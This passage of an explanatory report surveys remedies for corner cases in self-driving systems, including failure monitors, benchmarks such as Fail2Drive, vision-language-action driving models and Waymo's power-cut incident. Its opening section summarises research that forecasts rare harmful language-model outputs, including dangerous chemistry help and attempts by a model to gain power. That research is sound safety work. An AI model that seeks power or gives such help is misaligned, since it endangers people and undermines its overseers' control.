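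In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the model will respond in some unwanted way, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the unwanted response is a specific text, they can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, which lets them measure a probability of one in a billion without making a billion attempts.

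The forecast depends on the worst prompts. As the number of prompts n grows, the highest probability among them, pₙ, also tends to grow. Jones and colleagues found that the extreme end of the distribution follows a regular pattern, which amounts to

−ln pₙ ≈ C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that they estimate from the highest-scoring prompts in a small test. Every tenfold increase in prompts therefore reduces −ln pₙ by the same factor.

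Suppose that the worst of 100 test prompts has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of producing the unwanted response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, and the formula predicts that it will shrink to two-thirds of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance of the unwanted response to the worst one |
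|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

In this example, a developer who asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly not see the failure. According to the forecast, though, at least one prompt in a million will probably produce it fairly often.

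Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by running larger tests. The method predicted several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power, at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts in the small test. Most forecasts of the worst prompt's risk came within a factor of ten of the measured value. This is accurate enough to be useful because the risk can change by a factor of a million between the test and the release. Underestimates are the most serious errors, because they may lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing.

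The idea draws on earlier work on image classifiers and automated driving, and it could help with some corner cases on the road. It requires a failure named in advance and a measurable sign of a near miss, such as the probability that a perception network gives to "free road" when a tree is lying across it. Later prompts must also come from the same source as the tested ones. A new group of users, or someone deliberately trying to break the model, changes that source and can make the worst case much worse than the forecast.

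## Which remedies for corner cases work?

Once engineers have identified a type of failure, they usually collect examples of it and retrain the network. Other remedies are meant to address failures that nobody has identified, either by helping the network handle new scenes or by keeping the car safe when the network can't handle them.

### Collecting rare scenes from a fleet

A car records far more video than it can upload, so developers install triggers, short programs that save a clip when something specific happens. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described 221 of them, including one for mismatches between the camera and the radar. Tesla also ran new networks in "shadow mode", in which they made predictions without controlling the car and engineers looked for mistakes. Engineers add the saved clips to the training data, retrain the network, install the new version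 and repeat the process.

A larger fleet finds rare scenes much faster. Suppose a scene occurs once in a million miles and a network needs 1,000 examples of it. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would need almost five years to find that many. If the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's visibility investigation each cover 200 miles a week, they would need less than two weeks.

A data-collection trigger can record an event only if something in the car detects it. If a network classifies a road as clear when a tree is lying across it, the network's output will not reveal the mistake. A human driver's sudden braking can reveal it, but a driverless car has no such signal. Retraining can also fix only a narrow range of cases, as it did with KataGo's defences against ring attacks.

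Recordings of good driving also rarely show a car about to hit something, so a network trained to imitate them gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) addresses this by letting a model drive in a simulator and retraining it on the moments before a takeover became necessary. The paper tests the model on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that pairs familiar simulated routes with altered ones. On the altered routes, it succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than SimLingo, a model that drives with one camera. It slowed and stopped when vehicles blocked the whole road, although its training routes did not include that situation. This suggests that practice on near-failures can teach a general habit, but the model still failed on more than a third of the altered routes.

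### Simulated and generated scenes

Some scenes are too rare or dangerous to collect. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a network that generates what a car's sensors would record as it drives through an imagined scene. Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments, so that it produces laser readings as well as camera images. Engineers can alter a recorded drive or describe a new one in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant, but its announcement gave no measurement of how much simulating such scenes reduces failures on the road.

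Generated scenes have to be realistic in the features the network uses. If every generated elephant reflects laser light slightly wrongly, a network can learn to detect that error instead of the elephant, a shortcut like the hospital's metal token on an X-ray. Somebody also has to think of including an elephant in the scenes. Random variation helps with this, but a generator is most reliable for scenes that resemble its own training data.

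The best results from simulated training come from a benchmark that measures generalisation poorly. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a camera-based model that learned without human demonstrations. After its developers enlarged the training set with simulated data, it became, to their knowledge, the first end-to-end model to beat the human drivers' score of 94.8 on the original NAVSIM benchmark. But *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that the best models already exceed 90 there, and that every test starts from the position of a competent human driver. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can recover after drifting off course. Poh and colleagues found that most of its test scenes also lie within a few metres of a training scene.

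### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a network could tell that a scene was unfamiliar, the car could slow down or ask for help. A common method measures how undecided the network is. Some driving models score many possible paths, and software can turn the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then calculate their entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With four equally likely paths, the entropy is 1.39. If one path has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17. A monitor can slow the car whenever the entropy is high. However, the entropy can also be low when the network is wrong. A network that mistakes a picture of a road for a real one may give the path straight ahead a probability of 97%, and the monitor will not slow the car.

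False alarms are a harder problem because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one frame in 100,000 showed a dangerous unfamiliar scene, and a detector caught 95% of these frames but also flagged 5% of ordinary ones, only about one alarm in 5,300 would be genuine.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a monitor that slowed the car when a driving model, SparseDriveV2, gave its possible paths scores that were too close together. With the monitor, the success rate fell from 52.5% to 32.5% on 80 of Fail2Drive's altered routes and from 75.0% to 60.0% on the familiar versions. The monitor still missed some dangers. It acted only after three warnings in a row, a sensible protection against false alarms, but in one run the warnings stopped sooner and the car hit a pedestrian.

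Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, so it may be better to look for signs of an approaching failure. *SRP* (2026) does this with small models that use a driving network's internal activity to estimate the risk of a failure in the next two seconds. In its examples, the risk score rose before a red-light violation, a collision with another car and a collision with a guardrail. But the researchers chose thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of frames. At ten frames a second, that could mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, although many would be on consecutive frames. The warnings are useful for choosing which clips to save for retraining, where a false alarm does little harm, but that rate is far too high for emergency braking.

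### Driving models that reason in words

People often handle a strange scene by thinking about what it means, and developers hope that language models can help cars do the same. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning in between. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish two main designs. In one, a single model does everything from perception to planning. In the other, a slower model interprets the scene and guides a faster one that plans the path. Developers hope that in both designs, knowledge from the internet will fill gaps in the driving data, such as how to respond to a bear in the road.

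Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a short explanation linking the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving around a parked van, and then generates a path. On difficult scenes, Nvidia reported up to 12% better planning accuracy than for a version that produced only the path. The model ran in 99 milliseconds on a test car, fast enough for city driving. A weakness of the whole approach is that a model can generate a sensible explanation and then a path that does not match it. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the two, which improved their consistency by 37%.

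In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) use two models. The first describes the nearby traffic from an image of the road ahead and writes a detailed instruction, for example to brake hard and move slightly to the right before a stop sign. The second turns the instruction and the image into a path. Driving datasets seldom contain such instructions, so the team had a Gemini model write them from recorded manoeuvres. On Bench2Drive, a standard set of 220 simulated routes, SteerVLA had a driving score of 90.7 out of 100, against 85.9 for SimLingo. Using two models accounted for 2.9 points of the gain, and Gemini's richer labels for the other 1.9.

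The gain was 8.0 points on 11 types of scene that are rare on real roads, such as accidents and roadworks. This gain is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because models usually train on the same types of scene that benchmarks like this one use for testing, as Gerstenecker and colleagues note. SteerVLA did not improve on SimLingo at merging, and it uses only one camera. It also takes 2.51 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. Gao and colleagues did not try to speed it up, because they tested it in a simulator.

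It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributes. SimLingo can write about a scene before acting or skip the writing, and Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, repeatedly compared the two on every Bench2Drive route. Writing helped on 14.5% of the routes, did harm on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network, called BLUE, to turn the writing on or off at each moment. With BLUE, SimLingo wrote on only 21% of frames, its success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, and it ran two and a half times as fast.

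### What Fail2Drive shows

Fail2Drive is a better test of these models because its altered routes contain 17 types of scene that are new to the simulator, and its rules forbid training on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each system finished its route without a serious mistake.

| System | What it receives | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
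| BLUE | One camera | 84.0% | 59.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| BridgeDrive | Cameras and laser | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| PlanT 2.0, a trained network | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D, hand-written rules | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

BLUE improved on SimLingo by about the same amount on both kinds of scene, so the gap between the two kinds did not shrink (24.3 points for SimLingo, 25.0 for BLUE). BridgeDrive's 20-point gap also shows that a model can excel on familiar routes and still be unreliable on altered ones.

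PDMLite-F2D, in the bottom row, is given the position of every object, and its score hardly drops. This is weak evidence that perception is the bottleneck, because Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote the planner by extending an existing set of rules to cover these same scenes. They use it to check that each scene has a solution. Its 95.3% therefore shows that the test is fair, but is very weak evidence of how a planner handles surprises.

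PlanT 2.0 is a more informative comparison because it also receives true positions but learned to drive from examples. It lost 27 points. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0, although it still received the sign's exact position. It had learned a shortcut, changing lanes for cones, instead of learning to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

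Models with sensors made similar mistakes. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed. It also hit obstacles that were visible in its laser data. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo often wrote that it was following a car or cyclist that did not exist, and collided in 87% of those runs.

The losses were largest where the models had to do something new, such as wait behind a total blockage. In those scenes, the combined score for progress and success fell by an average of 54% across the four best models. When they only had to brake for something that looked different, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian, the score fell by 7%. The models had learned a fairly general rule about braking for things ahead, but had not learned what to do when the usual manoeuvres are impossible. These results come from a simulator with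 imperfect graphics, and the researchers don't claim that they transfer directly to real roads.

### Do the models use what they see?

A model that drives well on average might rely more on its recent speed and position than on the road ahead. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* by removing the camera image. Their model, Impromptu-VLA, also receives text describing the car's motion over the previous three seconds.

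On recorded drives, removing the image increased the average error of the planned path by only 7.1%, from 31 to 33 centimetres. Cars mostly continue what they are doing, so a model can predict the next few seconds quite well without the image. In a simulator, where the model's mistakes affected what happened next, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one example, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image but kept driving towards it when it did not.

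The model does use its camera, but a test on recorded drives barely shows it. The experiment covered only one model, which drove poorly, colliding in 76.6% of the simulated runs with the image and 79.3% without it. A misleading image may do more harm than no image, since coarse images reduced the safety score by up to 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image did.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in several models. They edited 246 recorded scenes that had a pedestrian nearby and compared the planned paths. Where the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. For every model, the typical change in distance from the pedestrian was 3 centimetres or less. The models might do better in real traffic, because in this test they planned each path once and could not react as the scene developed.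 But their benchmark scores do not show that they yield to pedestrians.

### Checking the network's plan

Other software can check a network's plan before the car acts, in case the network has ignored something in front of the car. *AutoAgent0* uses separate detectors to find objects, rejects paths that would hit them and, if no path is acceptable, uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre such as reversing or going around. The table shows each part's effect on SparseDriveV2, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

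| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rules that reject dangerous paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the rules and better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the rules, better detection and recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules prevented most collisions, but the car often stopped and never finished its route. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but caused some new collisions. On unfamiliar scenes alone, the complete system raised the success rate from 52.7% to 81.0%, a much larger gain than BLUE achieved.

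The bottom row also helps settle the question about perception, which becomes the bottleneck only after a system has a way to respond to unfamiliar objects. Better information about the scene added another 7 points once the car had rules for avoiding obstacles and a way to recover. PlanT 2.0 already had perfect information but could not use it.

A simpler guard had a similar effect. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) added rules to an existing model. These raised its success rate on unfamiliar scenes by 10.6 points and lowered it on familiar ones by 1.0. The driving score on unfamiliar scenes hardly changed, because it penalises a stalled car about as much as a collision, even though a stalled car is usually much better for the people nearby.

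In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure for a system without true object positions. They added programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or finding a gap in traffic, to BridgeDrive, and its average success rate over familiar and unfamiliar scenes rose from 85.0% to 96.5%. However, AI coding agents had revised the skills using 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes. The version from before those revisions provides fairer evidence. It raised the average success rate of another model, AutoMoT, from 64.0% to 82.0%. The revised version reached 89.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the test scenes. On longer routes never used for revisions, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52 out of 100, which is a large improvement but still a poor score.

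Slow responses limit the use of such systems. The recovery planner in *AutoAgent0* typically waits 4.7 seconds for an answer from Claude Opus 5, so it can help a car that has already stopped but not one about to hit something.

### Sensors, maps and operating limits

A car can also be safe in a scene that its network cannot interpret. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects a solid object whatever it is, and radar works in fog that blinds a camera. A simple rule can stop the car for anything solid in its lane. TransFuser++ drove into obstacles that its lidar had measured, so the rule has to act on the measurements even if the network does not.

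Additional sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a lidar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is hidden by dust thick enough to defeat both, they will both miss about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. Braking for everything that looks solid is also risky, because a car that stops suddenly for a drifting bag or a cloud of exhaust may be hit from behind.

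A detailed map shows where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be, so the car can drive correctly past a faded lane marking. A mismatch between the map and the sensor data indicates that something has changed, and the car can then slow down, stop or ask for help. The map has to be kept up to date, and roadworks often change a street before the map is corrected.

Developers can avoid some unfamiliar scenes by limiting where and when the car drives. They call these limits its operational design domain. A company that keeps its cars out of snow does not need a network that works in snow. If conditions change during a trip, the car has to detect the change and stop somewhere safe. The limits make the service smaller, as when Waymo withdrew from freeways, and they cannot exclude unfamiliar events on ordinary streets in good weather.

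ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, turns these measures into a procedure. It covers cars that work as designed but whose design is not good enough, as in the Cruise crash, whereas older safety standards deal mainly with parts that break. It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, engineers improve the system, restrict its use or arrange for it to stop or hand over control, and then test the result. They also search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving.

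Because developers can't list unknown hazards, the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and developers must set and justify that level themselves. Crash-free miles and the rate at which new kinds of unusual situation appear both count as evidence, with the weaknesses described earlier. The procedure makes a company consider what its cars do when they fail to interpret a scene, but a company that follows it carefully can still miss a hazard.

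### When every car asks for help

Many robotaxis stop and send a question to remote staff when they are unsure. This works well for one car because a person can often interpret a strange scene in seconds, but it relies on few cars needing help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could handle the scene itself. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that staff answered late. Cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

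A power cut could quickly overwhelm a fleet's remote assistants. Suppose 25 assistants serve 1,000 cars and take one minute to answer each question, so they can answer 1,500 questions an hour. That is more than enough if each car asks once per hour of driving. In a power cut, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. With 1,500 answers an hour shared among 1,000 cars, each car would get one only every 40 minutes, so it would spend 35 minutes stopped for every five it drove.

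The stopped cars could also block fire engines and one another. Human drivers caused delays at the dark traffic signals too, but they did not depend on a shared group of assistants. A rule that is cautious for one car can therefore be dangerous when a whole fleet follows it, and testing cars one at a time would not reveal the danger.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark traffic signals with fewer requests for confirmation. This should help in the next power cut, but not in a different kind of emergency.
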